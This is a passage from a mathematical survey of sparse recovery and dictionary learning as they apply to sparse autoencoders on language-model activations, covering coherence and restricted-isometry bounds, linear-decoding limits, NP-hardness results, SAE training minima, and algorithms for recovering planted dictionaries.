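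An outside atom has an inner product of at most $\mu$ with each of the $k$ atoms in the code, which makes at most $k\mu$ altogether. Turning these inner products into least-squares weights can enlarge their sum, because the $k$ atoms also overlap with one another, but only by a factor of $1/(1 - (k-1)\mu)$ or less. The test therefore succeeds whenever

$$\frac{k\mu}{1-(k-1)\mu} < 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

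Under this bound, orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit both return the true code for every choice of $k$ atoms and weights, and no other code is as sparse.

At realistic sizes, the bound allows only a few active atoms. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) includes a standard estimate of the coherence of a random dictionary. For a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, it gives $\mu \le 0.125$ with 99% probability, and the bound then allows four active atoms. Most pairs of atoms overlap far less, but $\mu$ is the largest overlap among half a trillion pairs.

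Better placement of the atoms helps only up to a point. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues discuss, states that $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions always have

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

For a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible coherence is 0.0156, so even a perfect arrangement would get a guarantee for only 32 active atoms. The same limit applies to trained dictionaries. Activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so an SAE with 16,384 latents cannot have a coherence below 0.019, however training arranges its atoms. The guarantee can therefore cover at most 26 active latents.

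The guarantee is pessimistic because its proof allows for the case where all $k$ active atoms overlap with an inactive atom by the maximum amount and in the same direction. In a random dictionary, the overlaps differ in sign and mostly cancel.

### Restricted isometry

The *restricted isometry property* (RIP) takes account of this cancellation by looking at whole groups of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has the property of order $s$ with constant $\delta_s$ if

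$$(1-\delta_s)\|x\|_2^2 \le \|Dx\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\|x\|_2^2$$

for every $x$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. Any $s$ atoms then behave almost as if they stood at right angles. If $\delta_{2k}$ is below 1, no non-zero $2k$-sparse vector maps to zero, so $k$-sparse codes are unique. A smaller constant also makes them easy to find. As Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, recount, basis pursuit recovers every $k$-sparse code exactly if $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$.

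RIP is sufficient but not necessary. The exact criterion for basis pursuit is the *nullspace property*, which requires that in every non-zero vector $v$ with $Dv = 0$, the $k$ largest absolute entries add up to less than half the sum of all absolute entries. The eleven-atom set cover dictionary fails it for $k = 2$. In the cancellation $T + U + V - \sqrt3 A - \sqrt3 B = 0$, the absolute weights on $A$ and $B$ add up to 3.46, more than half of the total of 6.46, so basis pursuit replaced $A + B$ with the other three atoms.

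In 2006 Candès, Romberg and Tao, and separately Donoho, showed that random dictionaries allow L1 recovery once $m$ is of the order of $k\ln(n/k)$. One way to explain the formula is to bound the probability that any group of $2k$ random atoms distorts some length by more than the permitted amount. For a single group, this probability falls exponentially with $m$. The logarithm of the number of groups grows only like $k\ln(n/k)$, so the probability that any group fails becomes negligible once $m$ exceeds a large enough multiple of that quantity.

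### What the count gives for a million features

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a model with $n = 10^6$ features, of which $k = 100$ are active. This gives $k\ln(n/k) = 100 \times 9.21$, or about 920 dimensions, well below the 4,096 of a typical language model layer.

The figure of 920 leaves out the constant in front of the formula. In their synthetic experiments, FISTA with the true dictionary went from poor to nearly perfect recovery at a constant of about 2, which would raise the requirement to about 1,840 dimensions. They measured this with 50 to 200 features and 3 to 10 active ones, so applying it to a million features is a long extrapolation. The experiments also used randomly drawn codes and noiseless activations.

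The constants in the RIP proof are much larger. With explicit values for Gaussian atoms, the counting argument needs more than 100,000 dimensions for the same $n$ and $k$, and at $m = 4{,}096$ it guarantees fewer active atoms than the coherence bound does. The RIP requirement grows more slowly with $k$, but this gives it an advantage only in much wider layers. For a layer of ordinary width, 1,840 is a reasonable expectation for typical codes and random atoms, but no theorem quoted here guarantees it for all codes.

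### Linear decoding needs more room

Basis pursuit and matching pursuit are non-linear because the atoms they use depend on the activation. A *linear decoder* applies one fixed matrix $B$ to every activation $y$ and estimates the strength of feature $i$ as $b_i^\top y$. Garg and colleagues distinguish between a network storing features linearly and a linear decoder being able to read them, which researchers often treat as the same claim. They ask how many dimensions a layer needs if the error $|b_i^\top Dx - x_i|$ must stay below $\varepsilon$ for every feature and every $k$-sparse code $x$ with entries between −1 and 1.

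About $k^2 \ln n$ dimensions, up to a factor that depends on $\varepsilon$, are enough to keep the interference in any reading to at most $\varepsilon$. One way to do this is to set $B = D$ and choose atoms with a coherence of $\varepsilon/k$, because $k$ active features then add at most $k \cdot \varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$ of interference.

The harder half of the result is that no choice of $B$ and $D$ does much better. The $n \times n$ matrix $B^\top D$ must have entries near 1 on its diagonal, yet its rank is at most $m$. A theorem of Alon states that a matrix with such a diagonal and uniformly small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If $m$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair in which one feature adds more than $\varepsilon/k$ to the reading of the other. Turán's theorem, a result about how many links a network must have if every large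 group of its nodes contains a linked pair, then yields one feature that suffers such interference from $2k$ others. At least $k$ of these push its reading in the same direction, and activating those $k$ together produces an error above $\varepsilon$. The number of dimensions must therefore be at least of the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}.$$

For a million features with 100 active, this expression equals 20,000, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare with the 920 for non-linear recovery. The comparison shows the difference in growth, $k^2$ versus $k$, better than it shows actual sizes, because the 20,000 omits an unknown constant and the dependence on $\varepsilon$. The theorem also requires $n > 5k^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is more than 20 million features at $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so it doesn't cover this example. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction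 unimportant because they mainly have in mind values of $k$ around $\log n$, but here $k$ is several times larger than $\log n$.

Applying a bias and a monotonic activation function to each reading separately does not change the order of growth. This covers a ReLU encoder but not TopK, where each latent's output depends on the other latents.

The requirement also concerns the worst case over all combinations of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one set of $k$ active features, draws the atoms at random and asks only for a small probability of failure. Without noise,

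$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

dimensions then suffice for all errors to stay below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. The growth is now linear in $k$, as it is for L1. The constants remain costly, though: a million features, 100 of them active, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1% give about 15,300 dimensions.

| Requirement for $n = 10^6$, $k = 100$ | Dimensions | Status of the figure |
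|---|---|---|
| Unique code, with unlimited computing time | 200 | exact for random atoms |
| L1 recovery, $k\ln(n/k)$ | 920 | constant omitted |
| L1 recovery with constant 2 | 1,840 | extrapolated from the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues |
| Linear decoding, one fixed set of active features | 15,300 | sufficient, by the bound of Vompa |
| Linear decoding, all sets of active features | 20,000 | lower bound of Garg and colleagues, constant omitted |
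| Coherence bound | over 38,000 | necessary for the guarantee, by the Welch bound |
| RIP proof with explicit constants | over 100,000 | sufficient for Gaussian atoms |

As a rough calculation, suppose a linear decoder works in 4,096 dimensions with random atoms, and the strengths of the 100 active features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The interference on any other feature is a sum of 100 small terms of random sign, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Among a million inactive features, about five will then read above 0.4 by chance. A threshold of 0.4 excludes nearly all the false readings but also misses the 40 or so active features weaker than 0.4. If all 100 had the same strength, a well-chosen threshold would miss only a few. The advantage of non-linear recovery depends heavily on how much the strengths vary, because an iterative solver can subtract the strong features first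 and so uncover the weak ones.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

Klindt and colleagues rely on compressed sensing to recover a network's features from its activations. However, the numbers above come from random dictionaries, and training can favor a non-random arrangement of features.

Correlation between features is one such reason. RIP covers every set of $k$ atoms, so it needs no assumption about which features occur together, but features that occur together may end up with similar directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose overlap helps decoding when they appear together but causes problems for "Christmas in July". Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which correlated features form clusters and rings that resemble structures found in language models. They also cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves.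 A dictionary that covers a curve with separate atoms must place neighbouring atoms close together. Hierarchy also makes directions more similar if those for "dog" and "cat" both contain a component for "animal".

One pair of similar atoms is enough to void the guarantees for the whole dictionary. If two atoms have an inner product of $\rho > 0$, their difference scaled by $1/\sqrt2$ has squared length $1 - \rho$ instead of 1, so $\delta_2$, and therefore $\delta_{2k}$, is at least $\rho$. An inner product above 0.414 therefore breaks the RIP condition, and one of 0.9 reduces the coherence bound to one active atom.

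Recovery can succeed even when the guarantee does not hold. A solver may confuse "Christmas" with "December" and still get the other 98 features right. In a more extreme case, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues contain pairs of opposite directions, which give a spark of 2 and a coherence of 1, the worst possible values. Non-negative features stored this way can still be read unless both features in a pair are active.

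Reconstruction error is a further obstacle. Under the same RIP condition, L1 recovery is stable, meaning that if the activation differs from $Dx$ by an error of length at most $\varepsilon$, the recovered code differs from the true one by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. This bound is useful for a precise scanner, but much less so for an SAE that leaves a tenth of an activation's squared length unexplained. If 100 nearly perpendicular features are active with strength 1, the activation's squared length is about 100, so the error has length about $\sqrt{10}$. Leaving ten of those features out of the code would also change it by $\sqrt{10}$, so the guarantee allows ten missed features even if the constant is 1.

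The harm the error does depends on its direction. In 4,096 dimensions, an error in a random direction adds about 0.05 to each reading, which would hide only weak features. If the error consists of real features that have no atoms in the dictionary, a solver may fit part of it with the wrong atoms, making the resulting code systematically misleading.

### Checking the conditions is itself hard

Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that it is NP-hard to compute a dictionary's spark, its RIP constants, or the best constant in the nullspace property. Researchers therefore can't generally rely on computing these quantities to check whether sparse recovery is easy for a particular dictionary.

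Their proof for the spark starts from the *clique* problem, which is to decide whether a network contains $q$ nodes that all link to one another. Each link becomes an atom, with a 1 in the rows of its two end nodes and a 0 in every other node's row. A clique of five nodes has ten links, but those ten atoms have non-zero entries in only five of the node rows. The proof then adds $\binom{q}{2} - q - 1$ rows, which is four for $q = 5$. The ten atoms now occupy nine rows, so they are dependent. The entries in the added rows ensure that no other set of ten links forms a minimal dependent group. Deciding whether such a group exists therefore also decides whether the network contains a clique of $q$ nodes.

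*Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) reduces the spark problem to testing for RIP. The reduction scales down a matrix of whole numbers so that it lengthens no vector, which guarantees the upper half of the RIP condition. If some $s$ atoms are dependent, a non-zero $s$-sparse vector maps to zero and the lower half fails for every $\delta$ below 1. Otherwise, the whole-number entries limit how short $Dx$ can be relative to an $s$-sparse $x$, and the condition holds for some $\delta$ below 1 but extremely close to it. An efficient RIP test would therefore solve the spark problem.

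That value of $\delta$ is far from the 0.414 that matters for L1 recovery, and the proof concerns the worst case. Of two later papers, *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) addresses the first limitation by studying approximate answers, and *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) addresses the second by studying average instances. Most random dictionaries of suitable size satisfy RIP, but this does not give a researcher an efficient way to confirm that a particular dictionary does.

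Coherence is the exception, because computing it takes one inner product per pair of atoms, or about 134 million for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. It can also certify a code after a solver finds it. The spark is always at least $1 + 1/\mu$, so any code that rebuilds an activation exactly with fewer than $\frac12(1 + 1/\mu)$ atoms must be the sparsest one. At $\mu = 0.125$, this covers codes of up to four atoms, but SAEs on language models commonly use tens of latents per activation and do not rebuild it exactly. If a model's features are well spread and the unexplained part of each activation is small, an iterative solver will probably find the right codes, but a researcher has no general way to certify that it has.

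## Learning the dictionary is NP-hard too

The classical dictionary-learning algorithms have to handle a hard sparse inference problem for every sample in every round. Tillmann points out that this suggests dictionary learning is hard but does not prove it. A different method might avoid the hard steps. It might also be possible to choose a dictionary whose codes are easy to find, whereas in sparse inference the dictionary is fixed.

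This freedom makes the problem trivial when there are enough atoms. If $n$ is as large as the number of samples $p$, the dictionary can contain every sample as an atom, and each code then needs only one non-zero entry. A hardness proof must therefore keep $n$ below $p$. In SAE training, $n$ is far below $p$, with thousands or millions of latents and billions of activations.

### From matrix sparsification to dictionary learning

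Write the samples as the columns of an $m \times p$ matrix $Y$ and their codes as the columns of an $n \times p$ matrix $X$. Tillmann studies the problem

$$\min_{D,\,X} \|X\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad DX = Y,$$

where $\|X\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries in all the codes together. The proof starts from *matrix sparsification*. Given an $m \times p$ matrix $M$ of rank $m$, this problem asks for an invertible matrix $B$ such that $BM$ has as few non-zero entries as possible. Multiplying by $B$ replaces the rows of $M$ with combinations of those rows, as Gaussian elimination does. McCormick showed in a 1983 thesis that matrix sparsification is NP-hard, by a reduction from max cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

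To turn matrix sparsification into dictionary learning, we set $Y = M$ and $n = m$. Because $Y$ has rank $m$, $DX$ can equal $Y$ only if the square matrix $D$ is invertible, so each dictionary allows exactly one set of codes, $X = D^{-1}M$. Minimising the number of non-zero entries in $X$ over all invertible $D$ is the same as minimising the number in $BM$ over all invertible $B$, where $B = D^{-1}$. The best dictionary is therefore the inverse of the best sparsifying matrix, and Gaussian elimination computes one from the other in polynomial time.

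The problem stays hard if the atoms must have length 1, because rescaling an atom does not change which coefficients are zero. It also stays hard if every entry of $M$ is zero or one, so the difficulty does not depend on extreme numbers.

The proof also does not rely on superposition. When $n = m$, the atoms form a basis, and finding a code for a given dictionary only requires solving linear equations, so all the difficulty lies in choosing the dictionary.

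### Four samples and two atoms

Suppose we have the samples $(1,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a dictionary of two atoms. Each sample needs at least one non-zero coefficient, so the total L0 is at least 4. A total of 4 would require every sample to be a multiple of an atom, which is impossible because the samples point in three different directions. The minimum is therefore 5, and two dictionaries achieve it, ignoring atom lengths.

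| Atoms | L0 for the two samples $(1,1)$ | L0 for $(1,0)$ | L0 for $(0,1)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ | 1 + 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ | 1 + 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The learner has to make a combinatorial choice about which directions get their own atoms. Gradually turning the atom $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ passes through dictionaries with a total of 6, so small improvements do not lead from one optimum to the other. The two optima tie, so the sparsest dictionary need not be unique.

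The optimal dictionary also depends on the exact objective. Both optimal dictionaries need a negative weight, as in $(0,1) = (1,1) - (1,0)$, and a ReLU encoder cannot produce one. If the weights must be non-negative, the only optimum is the pair $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with a total of 6. With atoms of length 1, this pair also has the lowest L1 penalty, at 6 compared with 6.24 for each of the other two dictionaries.

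### How good an approximation can be

*Matrix sparsification and the sparse null space problem* (Gottlieb and Neylon, 2010) describes a greedy method for the square case. It picks the combination of the rows of $M$ with the fewest non-zero entries, then repeatedly adds the sparsest combination that is independent of those already chosen, until it has $m$ rows. In the example, the rows are $(1,1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,0,1)$. The sparsest combination is their difference, $(0,0,1,-1)$, which has two non-zero entries. Either original row can come next, since each has three non-zero entries, and these two choices give the two optimal dictionaries.

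Coleman and Pothen had proved that this greedy method ends at an optimum if each pick is the sparsest available. Finding that pick is hard, but Gottlieb and Neylon show that it takes at most $m$ calls to a solver for exact sparse inference. If the solver has approximation factor $c$, the resulting dictionary's total L0 is also within a factor $c$ of the best.

They also prove that good approximations are hard to find. Their proof starts from a system of linear equations with no exact solution, where the task is to violate as few equations as possible. They build a large matrix from many copies of the system's right-hand side and far fewer copies of its coefficients, arranged so that the copies of the right-hand side cannot cancel each other. The number of non-zero entries left after sparsification is then almost proportional to the number of violated equations, so a good approximation to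 one problem gives a good approximation to the other.

Tillmann concludes from a closer reading of this argument that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the least total L0 within a factor of $2^{\log^{1-\varepsilon} m}$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Like the corresponding result for sparse inference, this assumes that some problems in NP have no quasi-polynomial algorithm. Tillmann leaves open whether the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP rules out even a constant-factor approximation in polynomial time.

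In the square case, any invertible dictionary is within a factor of $m$ of the best, because every non-zero sample needs at least one atom and at most $m$. The factor that the theorem rules out grows more slowly than any power of $m$, so the theorem does not exclude an algorithm that guarantees a factor of, for example, $\sqrt m$.

Tillmann also says it is unknown whether the problem is in NP, even for $n = m$. However, Gottlieb and Neylon credit McCormick with a proof that matrix sparsification is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. The greedy method supports their claim for samples with rational entries, because the positions of the zeros in each row it picks determine that row up to scale. An optimal solution can therefore be written with numbers of moderate length and checked quickly. This argument fails for $n > m$. The equation $DX = Y$ then multiplies unknowns by unknowns,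 and its sparsest solutions might need numbers too long to write down. If the problem is outside NP, it could be harder than the NP-complete problems.

### A fixed number of active atoms

Tillmann's theorem requires exact reconstruction and minimises L0. The versions with an L1 objective or a permitted error remained open in that paper, and an SAE with an L1 penalty has both. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, cover a different version, which fixes the number of active atoms and minimises the error:

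$$\min_{D,\,X} \|Y - DX\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in each code.}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. This is the TopK objective with the encoder removed, so the codes are free variables. The problem is NP-hard even with two atoms and only one active. Sparse inference is trivial in that case because it only compares two atoms, but finding the best pair of atoms is still hard.

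The reduction starts from the *densest cut* problem, which asks for a division of a network's nodes into groups $P$ and $Q$ that maximises the number of links between them divided by $|P|\,|Q|$. Each node becomes a sample and each link a row, with $+1$ for the node at one end, $-1$ for the node at the other end, and 0 elsewhere. Suppose for now that every active coefficient must equal 1. Each sample is then approximated by one of two atoms, and the best atom for a group is the average of its samples. If the network has $L$ links, $c$ of them between the groups, the total squared error is

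$$2L - p\,\frac{c}{|P|\,|Q|},$$

which is smallest for the densest cut. To remove the assumption about the coefficients, Razaviyayn and colleagues add one more row with the same enormous number, $6p^7$, in every sample. Up to a rescaling of the atoms, any coefficient noticeably different from 1 would then cause a larger error in that row than it could save elsewhere.

This theorem rules out only very accurate solutions. The proof applies only to algorithms whose squared error is within about $9/p^3$ of the minimum, so an algorithm that always came within 5% of the minimum would not contradict the theorem.

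### Local minima in SAE training

Neither theorem applies directly to an SAE, because both treat the codes as free variables and an SAE must compute them with its encoder. They do show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds the best dictionary and codes for every data set. Gradient descent would not be guaranteed to find them in any case, because on a non-convex loss it can stop at a point that is not the global minimum. Razaviyayn and colleagues prove that their own algorithms converge to stationary points, where the slope of the loss is zero, and many earlier dictionary-learning algorithms lack even that guarantee.

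Training an SAE also doesn't show how close the result is to the optimum. In basis pursuit, a single vector can prove that no code that reconstructs the input exactly has a smaller ℓ1 norm. An SAE's final loss gives only an upper bound on the minimum loss.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses the shape of the loss, without biases or penalties, when features are so rare that they almost always occur alone. As long as the set of features that activate each latent stays the same, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed. Tang and colleagues call this *piecewise biconvex*. The loss need not be convex in both together, so training can reach a *partial minimum*, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss.

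Their example has two equally common perpendicular features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and two latents, and TopK keeps one latent per input. Latent 1 has the encoder row $(1,1)$ and the decoder column $(\frac12, \frac12)$, and latent 2 is *dead*, meaning it never activates. Both features are then reconstructed as $(\frac12, \frac12)$, with a squared error of $\frac12$ each. The total loss is 1, although using one latent per feature would reduce it to 0. Small changes to the encoder and decoder together cannot lower the loss, because TopK still selects latent 1 for both features, and one atom cannot represent two perpendicular directions with a total error below 1.

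Tang and colleagues state a general theorem that partial minima exist for every feasible way of sharing features among latents, as long as each feature activates exactly one latent. This is too general. If feature 2 is twice as common as feature 1, alternately refitting the decoder and the encoder gradually turns latent 1 into a detector for feature 2, and no partial minimum exists in which latent 1 responds to both features. The proof shows that the loss is flat along each encoder row, but not in the other directions. Refitting still ends in a poor solution, with no latent for feature 1 and latent 2 still dead. If latent 2's encoder row has negative inner products with both features, no small change activates it, so gradient descent cannot revive it.

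This explains why practitioners use *resampling*, which resets dead latents to point towards poorly reconstructed activations. Tang and colleagues tested it on an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained for 30,000 steps on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Resampling after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss than standard training. The standard run had therefore not reached the global minimum, though it might have with more training.

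*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, the SAE loss on certain inputs has $2^d$ distinct local minima, where $d$ is the dimension. The count does not show how much worse these minima are than the best one, or how often training ends in them.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, examined which solutions training reaches on synthetic data. The data had 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active per sample on average. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, 20 in each of ten settings. All reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary. In every setting, fewer than 4% of the features had a closely matching atom of their own, and the codes had 10 to 28 times the true density of non-zero entries. Doubling the training time in one setting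 changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 runs with a standard minibatch optimiser also produced no full recovery, though a third of these had too few latents to succeed.

Within each setting, the losses from the 20 random starts agreed to three decimal places. A few unlucky starts are therefore unlikely to be the cause, but the common end point may not be the global minimum. Plascencia leaves open whether the cause is the one-pass encoder, the data or the path of the optimiser. Starting a run from the true dictionary would help to separate these. If that run settled at a lower loss, the other runs must have missed the global minimum. If it drifted away to the same end point, the training objective or the encoder would be the more likely cause.

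### The best dictionary and the true dictionary

In experiments like this one, researchers generate the samples from a known, or *planted*, dictionary and test whether an algorithm can find it. This task differs from minimising an objective on arbitrary data. NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so an algorithm might use the statistics of random codes to find a planted dictionary even if it cannot solve the instances built from max cut or densest cut.

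Some results place the planted dictionary at or near a favourable point of the SAE loss. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the squared loss of a ReLU autoencoder has a very small expected gradient near the planted dictionary when $n$ is large. Training that starts there would move slowly, but the result does not show that training from a random start gets there. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are the unique optimum of its SAE loss when features are extremely sparse and no two have a positive inner product. The second condition limits the theorem to at most $2m$ features in $m$ dimensions.

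Without such conditions, even a perfect optimiser can return the wrong dictionary. With four ReLU latents in two dimensions and no sparsity penalty, any two perpendicular directions and their opposites reconstruct every activation exactly, whatever the true features are. Tang and colleagues likewise found SAEs with almost zero loss that recovered none of the true features.

A sparsity objective does not always fix this. Suppose that the true features in the four-sample example are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and that they occur together in half of the samples. The true dictionary has a total L0 of 6, so an algorithm that minimised L0 perfectly would instead choose one of the two dictionaries with a total of 5. This happens because the two features always have equal strength when they occur together. If their strengths varied independently, the samples containing both would point in many different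 directions, and a single atom could match only one of them. The true dictionary would then be the unique optimum if each feature occurred alone in at least two samples.

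## When data determine the dictionary and an algorithm can find it

Data more varied than the four samples above can rule out every alternative dictionary. How varied the data must be is a separate question from whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find the dictionary, because a unique answer can still be hard to compute.

### How varied combinations fix the atoms

Suppose every activation has two active features whose strengths vary independently. The activations that use atoms 1 and 2 spread over one plane, and those that use atoms 1 and 3 spread over another. These two planes meet only in the line through $d_1$. Any other dictionary must cover the same planes with pairs of its own atoms. If it has no more atoms than the true dictionary, it can cover all the planes only if it has an atom on each line where they meet, which makes it the true dictionary up to order and scale.

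Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove this for any $k$. They assume that the true dictionary has a spark above $2k$, so that each activation has only one $k$-sparse code. They assume nothing about the rival except that it has $n$ atoms and uses at most $k$ per activation. Under these conditions, there is a set of

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

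codes whose activations fit only one dictionary.

The number comes from a pigeonhole argument. The codes are spread evenly over the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible supports, with $k\binom{n}{k}$ codes on each. The rival dictionary also has only $\binom{n}{k}$ supports, so among the activations with a given true support, at least $k$ must share a support in the rival. Those $k$ activations are linearly independent, so they span the space of their $k$ true atoms, and the rival's $k$ atoms must span the same space. The intersections of these spaces then identify the individual atoms.

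For 16 atoms with 3 active, the formula gives 940,800 activations. Hillar and Sommer also show that $k+1$ randomly drawn codes per support are enough with probability 1, which reduces the number to 2,240. With 16,384 atoms and 34 active, even this smaller number is about $2 \times 10^{106}$, whereas SAEs train on billions of activations.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the theorem to noisy data. If every reconstruction error is at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the recovered atoms differ from the true ones by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The data also need not contain every combination of atoms. A collection of supports is enough if every atom appears in the same number of supports and the supports containing any given atom have no other atom in common. For example, if nine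 atoms are arranged in a 3 × 3 grid, the three rows and three columns meet this condition because each row shares exactly one atom with each column. These six supports are enough, so the data need not include the other 78 possible triples.

The proof still needs more than $(k-1)\binom{n}{k}$ activations on each of these supports, because the rival dictionary could spread those activations over all of its own supports. These numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. In simulations with small collections of supports, a small fraction of these numbers was nearly always enough for the pigeonhole step.

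Their theorem also covers a learned dictionary that is too large, as an SAE's may well be. If the learned dictionary has $n'$ atoms and each true atom appears in $r$ of the supports, the theorem guarantees recovery of $n - (r-1)(n'-n)$ true atoms, provided $n'(r-1) < nr$. In the grid, $r = 2$, so each extra atom reduces the guaranteed number by one. Since $r$ is at least 2 whenever $k$ is, there is no guarantee once the learned dictionary is twice the true size.

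Many features of language violate the condition on supports. For example, every support that contains "dog" also contains "animal", so the supports containing "dog" always share both atoms. Checking whether a learned dictionary meets the conditions is also NP-hard in general, because these conditions include spark-like requirements.

### Finding a planted dictionary

Random codes determine the dictionary with far fewer samples. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) considers a square dictionary of $n$ atoms, each active independently with the same probability, and proves that on the order of $n \log n$ samples are enough to determine it with high probability. When only a few atoms are active per sample, a smaller order would fail because some atoms would probably never appear.

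Their argument is based on the rows of the code matrix $X$. Row $i$ lists the strength of atom $i$ in every sample, and most of its entries are zero. A combination of two rows is non-zero in nearly twice as many samples, because two given atoms are rarely active together. With a square dictionary, the rows of $Y$ and the rows of $X$ span the same space, so the sparsest vectors in the row space of $Y$ are the rows of $X$. Finding them is matrix sparsification, which is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices. Random codes make it easier because the rows of $X$ are clearly sparser than any other combination.

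To find the rows, Spielman and colleagues replace the count of non-zeros with the L1 norm and solve

$$\min_w \|w^\top Y\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top y^{(j)} = 1$$

for each sample $j$. The constraint rules out $w = 0$. It also favours the atom that is strongest in sample $j$, because the row of that atom needs the least rescaling to reach 1 there. The method provably works for $k$ up to about $\sqrt n$, with about $n^2\log^2 n$ samples, and programs of this kind fail once $k$ exceeds the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere* (2015), by Sun, Qu and Wright, raises the limit to a fixed fraction of $n$ by minimising a smooth version of the L1 norm over all directions $w$ of length 1.

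With more atoms than dimensions, the rows of $X$ no longer lie in the row space of $Y$. In *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013) instead find the samples that share an atom. Suppose for simplicity that every active coefficient is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Their algorithm then has four steps.

1. Take the inner product of every pair of samples. A single shared atom contributes $+1$ or $-1$. The remaining terms are inner products between different atoms, with random signs. For random atoms in 4,096 dimensions and $k = 10$, about 100 terms of typical size 0.016 add up to about 0.16. The algorithm links two samples if their inner product exceeds ½ in absolute value. It misses some links, because two shared atoms can cancel.
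2. Group the samples by atom. Each sample belongs to $k$ groups, so the groups overlap and the links alone do not separate them. The algorithm therefore tests triples. If three samples share an atom, most other samples with that atom link to all three. If no atom is common to all three, a fourth sample needs at least two particular atoms to link to all of them, which is much rarer. Counting common neighbours distinguishes the two cases.
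3. Estimate each atom from its group. Atom $i$ is active in every sample of group $i$, while any other atom is active in only a few of them. The samples therefore vary most along a direction close to $d_i$.
4. Refine the estimates by alternating between codes and atoms. The number of samples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

The limits on $k$ come from the first step. The interference grows like $k/\sqrt m$, so in 4,096 dimensions it matches the signal at about 64 active atoms. If the coefficients are all positive, as with ReLU latents, the roughly $k^2$ interference terms may all have the same sign. The test is then safe only if $k^2\mu$ is below about ½, where $\mu$ is the coherence.

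Other papers make a different trade-off between assumptions and sparsity. The method in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (2013), by Agarwal and colleagues, converges to the true dictionary if its initial estimate is close enough. *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (2014), by Barak, Kelner and Steurer, builds a polynomial from the samples and recovers the atoms from it. When a constant fraction of the atoms is active, the polynomial stays inaccurate no matter how many samples there are, so they use a slower method that tolerates large errors.

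| Method | Dictionary | Codes | Start | Largest $k$, constants omitted | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | square, any coherence | independent entries | none needed | $\sqrt n$ | polynomial |
| Sun and colleagues | square | independent entries | any | $n$ | polynomial |
| Arora and colleagues, random signs | coherence $\mu$ | nearly independent supports | none needed | $1/(\mu\log m)$, and just under $\sqrt n$ | polynomial, about $p^2m$ |
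| Arora and colleagues, any signs | coherence $\mu$ | weakly correlated supports | none needed | about $1/\sqrt\mu$, and $n^{1/4}$ | polynomial |
| Agarwal and colleagues | low coherence | random; independent ±1 in one paper | near the truth in the other | $m^{1/4}$ or $m^{1/6}$ | polynomial |
| Barak and colleagues | overcomplete | weaker conditions | none needed | almost $m$ | quasi-polynomial |

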